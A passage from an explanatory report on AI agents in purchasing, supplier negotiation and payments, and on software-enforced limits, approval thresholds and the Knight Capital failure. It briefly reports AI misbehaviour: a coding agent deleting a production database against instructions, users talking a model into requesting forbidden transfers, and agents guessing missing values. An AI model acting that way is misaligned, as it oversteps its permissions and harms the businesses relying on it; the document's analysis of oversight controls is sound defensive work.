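The network also builds the target from recent and forecast demand, so higher demand normally means a larger order. This structure gives training a sensible starting point but isn't a hard limit, because the network could in principle learn to undo it. The structure also makes an odd order easier to investigate, because a buyer can check the target and the stock count separately. Amazon researchers Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. They build known properties of good ordering rules into their networks to make them easier to interpret and more robust on new data.

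The published results are mostly favourable, but the comparisons vary a lot in quality. In this table, "days of stock" means the average time a unit stays in stock before someone buys it.

| Trial | Comparison | Stock | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, July 2024: 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | 9.53 days less | Stockout rate down 0.83% |
| Alibaba, April 2025: all imported and 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old software | 1 day less (imported), 2 days less (domestic) | No clear change |
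| Alibaba, July–August 2025: imported products | Same months of 2024 | 20% fewer days | Not noticeably worse |
| JD.com, September 2025: 331 snack products | Similar products, adjusted for the previous year | 4.07 days less | In-stock rate up 0.47% |

The largest gain, 9.53 days, is probably the least typical. Alibaba picked those products because they were doing badly, and products that do unusually badly in one period tend to improve in the next anyway. When nearly all products switched over, the gain was one or two days. That comparison relies on simulated results for the old software, but it covers the whole business.

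Zhao and colleagues, who ran the JD.com trial, give larger figures in their summary (5.27 fewer days of stock and a 2.29% better in-stock rate), but these compare the two groups only during the trial. Adjusting for the previous year, when both groups used the old software, removes most of the gain in availability, which suggests that the chosen products were already in stock more often. JD.com's managers had also favoured products whose orders people rarely changed, so the results may not carry over to products that need frequent human attention.

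Amazon's trials lasted longer. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three A/B tests at "a large e-retailer", each comparing a learned policy with the existing base-stock formula. The retailer is presumably Amazon, because *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), by the Amazon researchers Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, also reports the first test. In that test, stock fell by 15.2% with no measurable change in the score that the policy was trained to maximise. In the other two, the score rose by 3.5% and 2.7%, but stock also rose, by 11.1% and 3.3%. The better policy sometimes buys more, so a fall in stock alone does not show that ordering has improved.

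Promotions remain difficult for automated purchasing systems. Zhao and colleagues found that their model was too cautious before a big sales event because ordinary days dominated its training data. They trained it further on a small set of decisions by human experts. It then built up stock in advance and lost 14% fewer sales in a simulation of the event. This approach lets people contribute what they know about promotions without overriding individual orders, but only for events similar to ones the experts have already handled.

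Alibaba can keep products equally available with about 350 million yuan less inventory, which saves 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. Columbia Business School, where one of the DeepStock researchers works, puts these figures at about $50 million and $1.8 million. The annual saving is less than $2 for each product in each warehouse, not counting storage or spoilage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls DeepStock the clearest public case of a learned policy running a whole restocking operation, but notes that nobody has independently audited the results.

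All of these figures are averages, which can hide rare, large mistakes. Suppose 100 of Alibaba's million product-warehouse combinations held ten times their normal stock because of a data error. If all the combinations were the same size, average stock would rise by 0.09%, or about 40 minutes for a product that normally waits 30 days, which is too small to notice beside a saving of one or two days. The deployment results don't include how many extreme orders the executor placed or how many of them somebody stopped, and an outsider would need both numbers to judge how safe it is.

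### Purchasing agents in 2026

The systems at Alibaba, JD.com and Amazon are specialised programs that output numbers. Software companies now also sell purchasing agents that are built on language models and can read a supplier's email or fill in an order form. Retailers have been slower to let these agents buy things.

Walmart's assistant, Wally, enters data, analyses problems and does calculations for the company's merchants, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). It therefore mainly reads and recommends. Walmart also writes that agents in its supply chain help anticipate demand and decide "where inventory lives". That sounds closer to a system that carries out decisions, but Walmart doesn't say how many orders go out without a person's approval. TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach*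 (2026) reports that Bob Eddy, the head of BJ's Wholesale Club, said AI plans restocking for very different stores in ten seconds. Eddy was talking about speed, and a person may still have to approve the plans.

Vendors describe products that go further than this, but with less evidence. Crisp, a data company, told Modern Retail that its platform can help grocers work out weekly orders for hundreds or thousands of fresh products, but declined to name the retailers that use it. Duvo.ai's agents answer suppliers' price proposals, which is closer to negotiation than to restocking. The company's chief executive, Tomas Cupr, said, "You cannot expect this to be fully autonomous," and the agents pass angry suppliers to a person.

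GrubMarket, which sells software to food distributors, announced a purchase order agent on 10 November 2026. The agent reads invoices and receipts from suppliers, matches the products to the distributor's catalogue and drafts a purchase order, which staff can review before creating it. It seems to record purchases more than decide on them, because an invoice already contains the quantity. The announcement gave no rollout schedule and, as EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* notes, no accuracy figures or customer results.

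Letting a language model pick quantities is also technically risky, because it would give up the structure that Alibaba added to prevent blunders. *Large Language Newsvendor* tests whether such models share people's habit of ordering too close to average demand. A safer design would let the agent read the supplier's documents and leave the quantity to a formula or a learned policy, though the agent could still give that formula a wrong number, as in the case of the mean of 1,000.

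SAP and Blue Yonder both sell such software, but their executives differ on how much it can do alone. David Vallejo, a vice president at SAP, told TechTarget that the technology is probably more mature than customers' trust in it, and that companies can already let it make many low-impact decisions "lights out", meaning with no human involvement. Chris Burchett, a senior vice president at Blue Yonder, was more guarded, saying that software can reliably automate highly structured work such as loading trucks, but that agents have trouble when conditions depart from what their designers planned for.

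## Automated negotiation and payment

Negotiation software has to agree on price and terms with a supplier who wants something different, whereas purchasing software usually takes the supplier's price and terms as given. Walmart's version negotiates by chatbot, and staff step in only when a case falls outside limits they set in advance.

### How Walmart's chatbot bargains

Large companies usually negotiate only with their major suppliers, which make up about a fifth of suppliers and 80% of the budget, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. They offer the rest, known as tail-end suppliers, a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract. Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate with tail-end suppliers too.

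Before the bargaining starts, Walmart's staff choose which suppliers to approach, which terms are negotiable and how far each term may move. Besides the price, those terms can include the payment date, the notice either side must give to end the contract, and the range of products the supplier may sell. Pactum's *Capture savings* adds that customers can set different limits for each region or category, and that anything outside those limits goes to staff. The chatbot then negotiates without the buyer, presenting options to a person at the supplier, who can accept or make a counteroffer.

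Paying early can benefit both sides when the supplier borrows at a higher rate than the buyer. Suppose Walmart borrows at 5% a year and a small supplier at 12%. If Walmart pays a $100,000 invoice 30 days early, it loses $411 in interest and the supplier saves $986, so any discount between those amounts leaves both better off. Staff might therefore let the chatbot offer early payment for a discount of at least 0.5%. A supplier who offers 0.6% gets a deal at once, but one who wants to change who pays for damaged goods has to wait for a person, because that isn't on the list of tradable terms.

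According to BrainStation's *Walmart Automates Supplier Negotiations with AI Platform Pactum*, finished deals go straight into Walmart's systems "for inspection", which suggests that any check by Walmart's staff comes after the deal is made. Revilla and Saenz (2025) likewise report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart settles restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, which makes the chatbot an executor.

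MIT Sloan Management Review describes tools of this kind as deterministic, "thus eliminating the possibility of surprise results". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so a supplier can't win concessions by charming it, as customers did with the language model that ran Anthropic's experimental shop. But this doesn't protect Walmart from mistakes in its own settings. If someone types 5 days instead of 50 as the shortest payment term, the chatbot will concede 5 days to every supplier who holds out for it, and it can run 2,000 negotiations at once.

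The only person in each negotiation works for the supplier, and is a decent check on errors that hurt the supplier but almost no check on errors that hurt Walmart. If a wrong setting makes Walmart's offer too harsh, the supplier will probably refuse it or complain, but if the offer is too generous, the supplier has every reason to accept it quickly and say nothing.

### What the pilot measured

The best-known figures come from *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 Harvard Business Review article by Van Hoek and colleagues. One co-author, Michael DeWitt, was Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, so the article is partly the company's account of its own project. Walmart tried the chatbot on 89 suppliers, hoping to reach agreement with 20% of them, and reached agreement with 64% in an average of 11 days. It saved 1.5% on average and got longer payment terms, with a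 reported figure of 35 days. In later use, the chatbot reached agreement with 68% of suppliers and saved 3%.

The rise from 64% to 68% means little, because with only 89 suppliers in the pilot, chance alone could move the 64% by about ten percentage points either way. A high agreement rate also isn't necessarily a good result, since a chatbot can close more deals by conceding more. The savings suggest that Walmart did more than make concessions, but they are modest. If the 1.5% covers only the contracts that the chatbot closed, and the suppliers were of similar size, Walmart saved just under 1% across all 89. That is far less than the 17% to 40% of a deal's value that inefficient contracting costs firms, according to an estimate by the consultancy KPMG that BrainStation cites.

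The payment terms are harder to value because the commonly quoted 35 days could be either the extension itself or the new average term. At the interest rates above, delaying payment of a $100,000 invoice by 35 days is worth $479 to Walmart and costs the supplier $1,151. Extending the term from 30 days to 35 would cost the supplier only $164. In both cases, the delay costs the supplier more than twice what Walmart gains, so it is a bad trade overall unless the supplier gets something else it values. MIT Sloan Management Review lists better termination conditions, early payment and chances to sell more among the things suppliers received.

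It also gives a much higher figure for savings, 7% to 10%, after Walmart extended the chatbot to mid-sized suppliers and more countries. The figures of 1.5%, 3% and 7–10% don't establish a steady improvement, because the suppliers and countries changed and it isn't clear what price each saving was measured against. Walmart International's gain of "5% or more" on over $7 billion of spending doesn't establish one either, because it covers automated negotiation of every kind, including electronic auctions in which suppliers bid against one another.

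None of these figures shows how suppliers fared. In follow-up surveys, 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Those are good results for people used to take-it-or-leave-it contracts, but a supplier can like the process and still end up with a thinner margin. That supplier might cut quality or stop supplying Walmart a year later, well after anyone counted the savings. Thunderbird School of Global Management, which teaches a case on Pactum, lists supplier relationships among the difficulties companies had.

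The pilot also didn't compare the software with Walmart's own staff negotiating with similar suppliers. Since Walmart had rarely bargained with tail-end suppliers before, much of the gain may have come from negotiating at all rather than from the software. An emailed form with the same options might have done nearly as well, and testing one would probably have been the most useful addition to the pilot for a company deciding whether to buy the software.

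### Maersk's final approval

The Danish shipping company Maersk uses a negotiating chatbot mostly for inland transport, where the volumes are too small to justify an auction. Maersk picks a supplier for each region in advance, and the chatbot negotiates when the company needs that supplier. Revilla and Saenz report that the chatbot got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, and that a human expert approves the final agreement.

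At five minutes each, approving 2,000 agreements would take an expert 167 hours, or about a month of work, and a transport job may be too urgent to wait that long. However, the expert can reject a price that is within the permitted range but no longer reasonable, for example because fuel costs fell last week. Approval also makes more sense for software that changes with experience, as Maersk's apparently does, because its past deals are a weaker guide to its next one.

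Neither account gives the number of agreements that Maersk's staff turned down, so it is unknown whether the expert catches anything. Comparing savings at the two companies does not show the value of approval either, because Maersk's savings figure of 7% to 8% covers $1 billion of annual spending, most types of automated negotiation and very different goods.

In the cases so far, a person has represented the supplier, but that may change. Steve Maucieri, head of the American cable distributor Genuine Cable Group, told MIT Sloan Management Review that he expects many of his customers to use chatbots to negotiate with his company, which was training its own.

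### A currency exchange between two agents

JPMorgan and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, simulated currency trades in a test in which each company had an agent. The test ran on Kinexys, JPMorgan's private blockchain (a shared digital ledger of transactions), and the companies presented it in Singapore in November 2026. iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* gives the most detailed account.

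The scenario involved a company with subsidiaries in Frankfurt and London. Whenever the Frankfurt account fell below €4.5 million, Hyundai Card's agent had to top it up with pounds from London. It asked three banks for quotes, two of them simulated, and chose the best offer for up to €800,000. JPMorgan's agent checked the Hyundai Card agent's identity and authority before making the exchange. Singh reports that requests within the limits went through automatically, while the system rejected the others or sent them to a person. In the demonstration, it blocked a trade that would have taken the London account below its own minimum.

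Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys used a larger, hypothetical limit to explain the idea to CNBC. If a company authorises an agent to transact up to $5 million, the system automatically rejects any request above that. "You are going to draw a box around the agent," Toh said, as quoted in CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*.

Rejecting a request and referring it to a person have different consequences. Suppose an account is short by $5.2 million on a Saturday night. If the system rejects a request to cover the shortfall, the account stays short until someone notices, whereas if it refers the request, the account stays short until someone answers. Kinexys runs all year and outside banking hours, but a finance department usually doesn't, so companies that want the speed would also need somebody on call.

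A limit on trade size, like the wholesaler's spending cap, does not stop a wrong trade of ordinary size. If a faulty record showed €3.8 million in Frankfurt when the account really held €4.6 million, the agent would buy €700,000 that nobody needed, and the trade could pass every check described above. The loss would be small because the company would still own the euros. If each exchange cost 0.1%, buying them and changing them back would cost about €1,400, whereas a payment of €700,000 to the wrong company could lose the whole sum. Moving money between a company's own accounts is therefore a lower-risk place to start, but success there is little evidence that an agent can safely pay outsiders.

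It's also unclear how much the agents added. PYMNTS's *BMW Helps JPMorgan Drive Blockchain-Based FX Payments* describes a December 2025 transaction in which the carmaker exchanged euros for dollars on the same platform without an agent. BMW's treasury staff set conditions in advance, and the exchange went ahead when they were met. Keeping €4.5 million in an account and picking the cheapest of three quotes doesn't obviously need a language model either. The test was meant to show that two institutions' agents can deal with each other, but Kinexys built both agents, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

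In the first half of 2027, the companies plan to have several agents negotiate, reach agreements and pay one another. This should be a harder test, because there would be no person on the other side to refuse a bad offer, as there is in Walmart's case. Tianyi Jiang, head of the software company AvePoint, warns that one faulty agent could pass wrong data to others and set off a chain of mistaken transfers before a person can step in.

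AvePoint's survey supports this worry less than some reports suggest. CryptoPotato writes that unauthorised actions by agents caused at least 34% of agent-related security breaches. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *JP Morgan* (2026), the 34.1% is a share of the companies that reported such incidents, and the actions included changes to data as well as transactions. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often payment agents fail.

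### Shopping agents with a spending limit

Walmart announced a consumer version of the same arrangement on 21 October 2026. Its "Agent Profiles", due to start within a month, will let shoppers register each AI assistant they use, such as Meta's Muse, as a separate profile in their Walmart account. They can then approve every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

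A shopping agent is only partly like an authorised user on a card account. An authorised user normally has a card, while CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that agents won't have access to payment card data. Walmart can also block an agent that breaks its rules, and the shopper can withdraw an agent's access at any time. But an authorised user generally knows what the household eats, and an agent may not, so it could order $90 of the wrong baby formula without exceeding a $100 limit.

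News reports of the announcement do not specify whether the limit applies to each order or to a running total. If it applies to each order, an agent that places two $100 orders a week could spend over $10,000 a year.

Approving every purchase may work better for a shopper than for a purchasing department, because the shopper knows what they wanted, pays for mistakes and has perhaps a few orders a week to review. But it removes much of the convenience, so shoppers who find the agent reliable will be tempted to let it buy within a limit instead. That could be sensible for milk and a poor idea for a birthday present, but Walmart has described a choice for each agent, not for each kind of product.

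### Who sets the bounds and who pays

| Case | Who sets the bounds | Who bears a bad deal within them |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart's supplier chatbot | Walmart's staff | Walmart or the supplier, whichever conceded too much |
| Maersk's transport chatbot | Maersk's staff, who also approve each agreement | Maersk or the supplier |
| JPMorgan and Hyundai Card | Hyundai Card | Nobody in the simulation; unsettled for real money |
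| Agent Profiles | The shopper, from options Walmart offers | The shopper, unless Walmart takes the goods back |

People have the most reason to set limits carefully when they bear the losses from mistakes. A shopper who picks a $50 limit over a $200 one is deciding how much of their own money to risk. Walmart's buyers similarly risk their company's money when they decide how much the chatbot may concede, but the supplier bears the risk when they decide how hard it may push. The supplier has no say in the chatbot's negotiating range and can only refuse the deal.

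The software's provider may also have different incentives. Genuine Cable Group pays its provider a share of the savings, which makes the project low-risk for the company. But the provider earns more when the chatbot negotiates a bigger discount and, as far as the published description shows, loses nothing if the supplier delivers late. Revilla and Saenz say the company, not the software, is responsible for mistakes, so a customer on these terms would want to set the chatbot's limits itself.

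When a shopping agent makes a mistake, the retailer or card company can bear some of the customer's loss. Walmart's returns policy still applies when an agent gets an order wrong, according to iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*. A customer could return baby formula ordered by mistake, but the policy is less useful for food that has already been eaten. American Express has gone further and offered to protect customers against agents' errors. When Fortune (2026) asked what this would cost, the company said that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring it more transactions. Other card issuers are more wary, and JPMorgan blocks agents that shop with its customers' card numbers.

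A spending limit makes it harder to settle whether a customer authorised a particular purchase. Fortune reports that banks worry about customers disputing transactions they claim they never authorised under Visa's plan for purchases through ChatGPT. A record of the shopper approving the exact item would settle such a dispute, but a shopper who only allowed an agent to spend up to $100 authorised the amount without seeing the item.

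## Limits enforced by software

According to Baracaldo (2026) in *From Alignment to Access Control*, software that enforces hard limits usually has two components. An enforcement point intercepts every action, and a decision point checks the rules and allows or denies the action. The company can then change a rule without modifying the executor.

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, built a system for companies that manage many brands and locations. Every action must pass through one gateway, which checks its format, the user's permissions, the brand and location it affects, its risk, and whether it repeats an earlier action. Medium-risk and high-risk tasks wait for a person's approval, and they keep waiting even if the system restarts.

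### The main kinds of hard limit

| Limit | What the software checks | When | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Whether the executor, and the person it acts for, may use this action at all | Before the executor plans, and again before the action | The executor never sees the action, or the software blocks it |
| List of typed actions | Whether the proposal is on the list and each field holds the right kind of value | After the proposal, before the action | The software returns an error naming the faulty field |
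| Cap on amount | The size of this one order or payment | Before each action | The software blocks it or passes it to a person |
| Cap on rate of change | The number of actions, or the size of a change, within a set time | Before each action | The software blocks or delays further actions |
| Cumulative budget | Everything spent or promised so far, plus this action | Before each action | The software blocks anything that would exceed the total |
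| Automatic stop | Signs of a fault across many actions, such as more orders going out than came in | Continuously | The software blocks every action until a person restarts the executor |

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) shows how one record can hold several of these limits. The example agent may spend at most $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a day, and make at most 60 calls a minute. If a payment is too large, the software blocks it and returns a reason code, which the agent can use to explain the refusal to its user. Uchibeke, who founded the company that runs this system, reports that each check typically takes about a twentieth of a second.

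### One request from proposal to execution

Sohail and Haider built and tested typed actions inside an application for managing clients. The model could propose only six actions, such as creating a client or an invoice. Each action's definition lists its fields, who may use it, how to validate the values, and which of the application's own functions carries it out.

Before the model plans anything, the software works out which of the system's six actions the user may perform and shows the model only those. In one test, a user asked the system to create a client and then an invoice for that client. A user with restricted rights was allowed three of the actions. When that user asked for a new client, the model answered that it didn't have that capability.

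If the user has the necessary permissions, the model proposes both actions and fills in their fields. The software checks the permissions again, in case they have changed, and looks for missing fields. It then applies the same validation rules the application uses when a person fills in the form. If the email address and phone number are missing, the software returns an error listing them, and the model can prompt the user for them.

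Because the request has several steps, the software holds it for approval and shows the user the planned actions. The user can approve them, remove one or cancel everything. After approval, the software calls the application's ordinary functions, which check the user's rights again before saving anything. The model has no direct access to the database.

These checks can't determine which client a user means. The request "Update John's phone number" can have a valid value in every field and still be ambiguous, as it was in the test data, which contained three Johns. The update action therefore includes a search. If several clients match, the software changes nothing and prompts the user to choose one.

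### What the test found

Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks in seven groups on a test copy of the application, using GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model. They ran each task once with the full system and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off. The full system completed 23 tasks and made no unsafe changes. With the three checks off, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong client's record. The application's own checks still blocked three actions that the user had no right to perform.

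A difference of two errors to none is weak evidence, because if both setups were equally risky, both errors would still fall in the unprotected one about a quarter of the time. Sohail and Haider reply that checks written in code need no repeated trials, since the same input always gives the same result. That is a fair point about permissions, but the handling of ambiguous names also depends on what the model writes, and even the full system asked for clarification in only three of four such cases.

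More surprisingly, the system completed more tasks with the checks on. When the software listed the missing fields, the model requested them and finished in one round. When it received only a general failure message, it guessed the values and succeeded on the third attempt. The paper counts that attempt as a safe success, although an invented phone number in a client record would itself be a problem.

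Some of the gain may come from how the researchers switched the checks off. Every multi-step task failed without the approval gate because the model sent all the steps in rapid succession. For example, an invoice can't be sent to a client that hasn't been created yet. A system designed to run without the gate would presumably wait for each step to finish.

The study covers one application and didn't switch off the checks one at a time, so it can't show which mattered most. Its claim that the full system works 13.5 times faster than a person is based on industry timings, since nobody did the tasks by hand.

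In larger tests, checks have both raised and lowered the share of tasks that AI systems complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares each action with written rules and with what has happened so far. In simulated airline customer service, the monitor raised the share of successful tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. On another benchmark, the researchers' rules against malicious instructions cut success on ordinary tasks from 84% to 63%. Checks probably help when refusals include guidance on how to comply, and hinder the work when they block legitimate ways to do it.

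### Why a rule in the prompt is weaker

A limit written in the model's prompt, such as "never pay more than $5,000", is much easier to set up than a gateway, but the model may not comply. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete data, the deletion would have failed even though the agent ignored its instructions.

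A rule given to a language model is text that influences what the model writes next, as are the task, the documents it reads and any error messages. Any of these can outweigh the rule, but they can't change the result of a check outside the model, such as the wholesaler's $5,000 cap. In a public contest that Uchibeke's company ran, people talked the model into requesting forbidden transfers, but the software blocked the transfers.

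Adding a rule to the prompt can increase violations. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that plan responses to computer security incidents. Adding the same policy text lowered the share of runs with violations from 54% to 47% for a GPT model, but raised it from 36% to 87% for a Claude model. These figures come from one version of the prompt. Another wording might have worked better, but a company would have to test every wording with every model. A fixed program that checked the finished plans removed 466 actions that needed approval, and the remaining actions still covered every part of the task.

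Software can also enforce the order of events. Palumbo and colleagues tested agents that had to get approval before reading a database of drug labels. Without a software monitor, the agents complied in none of 15 trials. With one, they complied in all 15, because the monitor blocked their first attempt and returned a message identifying what was missing. The monitor added about eight seconds to each trial.

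Prompts are still useful. Telling the model about a limit keeps it from proposing actions that the software will block, and some rules, such as "be polite to suppliers", can't be tested exactly. Baracaldo therefore shares IMDA's preference for hard limits, but only for rules precise enough for software to enforce.

### When authority or data is missing

A system "fails closed" if it refuses an action when it can't complete a permission check, perhaps because the permission service is down or nobody can find the approval. Uchibeke's software blocks an action if it can't reach the authorization service or find a policy, and Sohail and Haider's removes an action from the model's list if the permission check crashes. If a system treated an incomplete check as approval, one outage could remove every limit at once, possibly while other systems were also failing.

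Refusing is also usually the less harmful mistake, because a company can send a late payment tomorrow but may never recover a wrong one. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send it until it has the required approval. It also suggests escalating or narrowing the action. If the tomato wholesaler's stock record is unavailable, for example, the executor could order one day's supply and ask a buyer about the rest.

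Refusing an action is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. Baracaldo mentions "break-the-glass" rules in hospitals, which let an emergency doctor open a patient's chart without the usual permission, because the patient could die if the system refused. Whether software allows or refuses an action by default should depend on which mistake would do more harm.

Data can also be present but wrong, with no obvious signal to make the system stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight, a large US stockbroker, ran a weekend recovery drill with test data in October 2011. Knight had no check for stale data, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

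### Twenty payments of $5 million

JPMorgan used a $5 million payment limit as an example when explaining its payment agents. Unless another limit covers the total, an agent could still make twenty payments of $5 million, or $100 million in all. A cumulative budget of $20 million a day would allow four of those payments in a day and block the fifth.

The budget has to count payments that the software has approved but the bank hasn't yet completed. Otherwise all twenty payments could go out before the first one appears in the total. A budget that resets at midnight also lets an executor spend the full amount at 11:59 p.m. and again at 12:01 a.m., so a rolling 24-hour total is safer. If a company runs ten copies of an executor, they need to share one budget, or the real limit is $200 million.

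A written daily cap isn't enough either. The record in Uchibeke's example includes one, but Uchibeke acknowledges that the software checks each call separately, so many small transfers could together exceed a total limit. Running totals appear only in a draft of the next version. The other two limits, $5,000 a transaction and 60 calls a minute, would allow $300,000 a minute.

### Permitted actions that do harm

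*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The user is allowed to share files and the request is well formed, so the assistant shares all three documents in the folder. But one is a confidential file about pay, which the human resources department has temporarily put there under the name "Team Reference Sheet". Nothing the assistant can see marks the file as confidential.

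Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 cases like this, and each model broke the company's policy in 90% to 98% of them. Adding the rules to the prompt cut the average violation rate from 95.3% to 40.7%. The models still lacked the facts that the rules depended on, such as who may read a file or whether a contact has left the company.

A program that checked only the content of each action classified 69% of cases correctly, including harmless ones. One that could look up the hidden facts classified 93% correctly, but the benchmark gave it a complete record of every person and document, and a real company's records are likely to have gaps. If nobody has recorded that the pay file is confidential, no hard limit can protect it, and the company depends on someone noticing that it is confidential.

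### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, used no AI, but like an executor, it sent orders to the market without human approval. It split a customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders for different exchanges. The SEC traces the failure back nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
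2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a parent order. Nobody tested Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. No second person checked the work.
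5. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
6. After the market opened, 212 parent orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after it had filled them.
7. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. This started Power Peg on those too.

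In the roughly 45 minutes that the fault lasted, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight's checks against bad orders ran before the orders reached SMARS. They correctly passed the 212 parent orders, which the fault then multiplied, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not send this information to SMARS.

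The surplus shares went into an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. There was also a price cap, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

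The SEC notes that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the whole event. That check would have caught this mistake, but an automatic stop on SMARS's output could have contained many others, including ones nobody had thought of. After its 2011 loss, Knight had fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight similarly confirmed that existing controls worked but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

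Executors built on language models can have the same gap. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor checks only actions that pass through the channels it covers, so if an agent's code opens its own network connection, the monitor can't block what the code sends over it. A check should therefore come after the last component that can change or repeat an action, and every action should have to pass through it.

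### The market access rule

Knight's failure broke an existing rule, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings about its conduct.

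The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires several of the limits described above. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders outside reasonable limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates;
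- orders from people or accounts that the broker hasn't authorized.

Surveillance staff must also receive reports immediately after each trade. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, review all its controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC held that this was not a certification that the controls complied.

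The rule doesn't set the limits, because a sensible limit for a large bank would be useless for a small broker. Firms can therefore set limits so high that they never block anything. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists unreasonable thresholds among the problems its examiners find. Some firms exempt certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight's price cap exempted orders from before the opening. Others run several separate controls without checking the total, or raise a limit for a day without making sure it comes back down.

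FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order outright, from soft blocks, which an employee can release after a review. It recommends that the employee record the reason for each release and that a supervisor check those reasons separately. It also recommends testing regularly that hard blocks trigger.

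## Choosing which actions a person must approve

Hard limits can't stop a wrong order of ordinary size, so a company that wants to catch one needs a person to review it before it goes through. Most orders are fine, and nobody has time to review them all, so the company has to work out which ones are worth reviewing.

### When a review pays for itself

A review costs money every time, but it saves money only if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss that the company avoids by stopping a wrong action, and *r* the cost of one review. Out of 1,000 actions, 1,000*p* are wrong and the reviewer stops 1,000*pc* of them, which saves 1,000*pcL*. The reviews cost 1,000*r*. A review therefore pays for itself on average when

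*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Suppose a buyer catches half of all bad orders (*c* = 0.5) and each review takes three minutes, which costs $3 at $60 an hour. A routine reorder has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and stopping a wrong one saves $400. Reviewing it saves an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × $400 = $1, so the company loses an average of $2 per review. An order from a new supplier has a 5% chance of being wrong, and stopping a wrong one saves $2,000. Reviewing it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $50.

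Training the buyer wouldn't make the first review worthwhile, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $2 per order. The second review is worth doing even if the buyer catches just 4% of bad orders.

*L* can be much smaller than the order's price. If the wholesaler can return $2,000 of surplus tomatoes for a 20% fee, stopping the order saves only $400.

Reviews have two further costs. Waiting for an answer costs an amount *d*, for example in lost sales, and reviewers sometimes reject good actions. If a reviewer rejects a share *f* of the good ones, at a cost of *G* each, the full rule is

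*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

For the new supplier's order, suppose the delay costs $5, the buyer rejects 4% of good orders, and each of those rejections costs $150. The right-hand side is then $3 + $5 + $5.70 = $13.70, and the review is still worthwhile. If the delay costs $45 instead, because the goods are for a festival this weekend, the total is $53.70 and the review isn't worthwhile.

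Reviewing an action afterward avoids the delay, but *L* is then only the amount the company can still recover. If cancelling later would recover $1,500 of the $2,000, the review would be worth $37.50. That is better than prior approval if the delay costs more than $12.50.

These are averages, so a company might sensibly require approval for some payments that fail the test, such as one large enough to bankrupt it. People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, even though it costs more than their average loss.

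### The usual triggers and how they misfire

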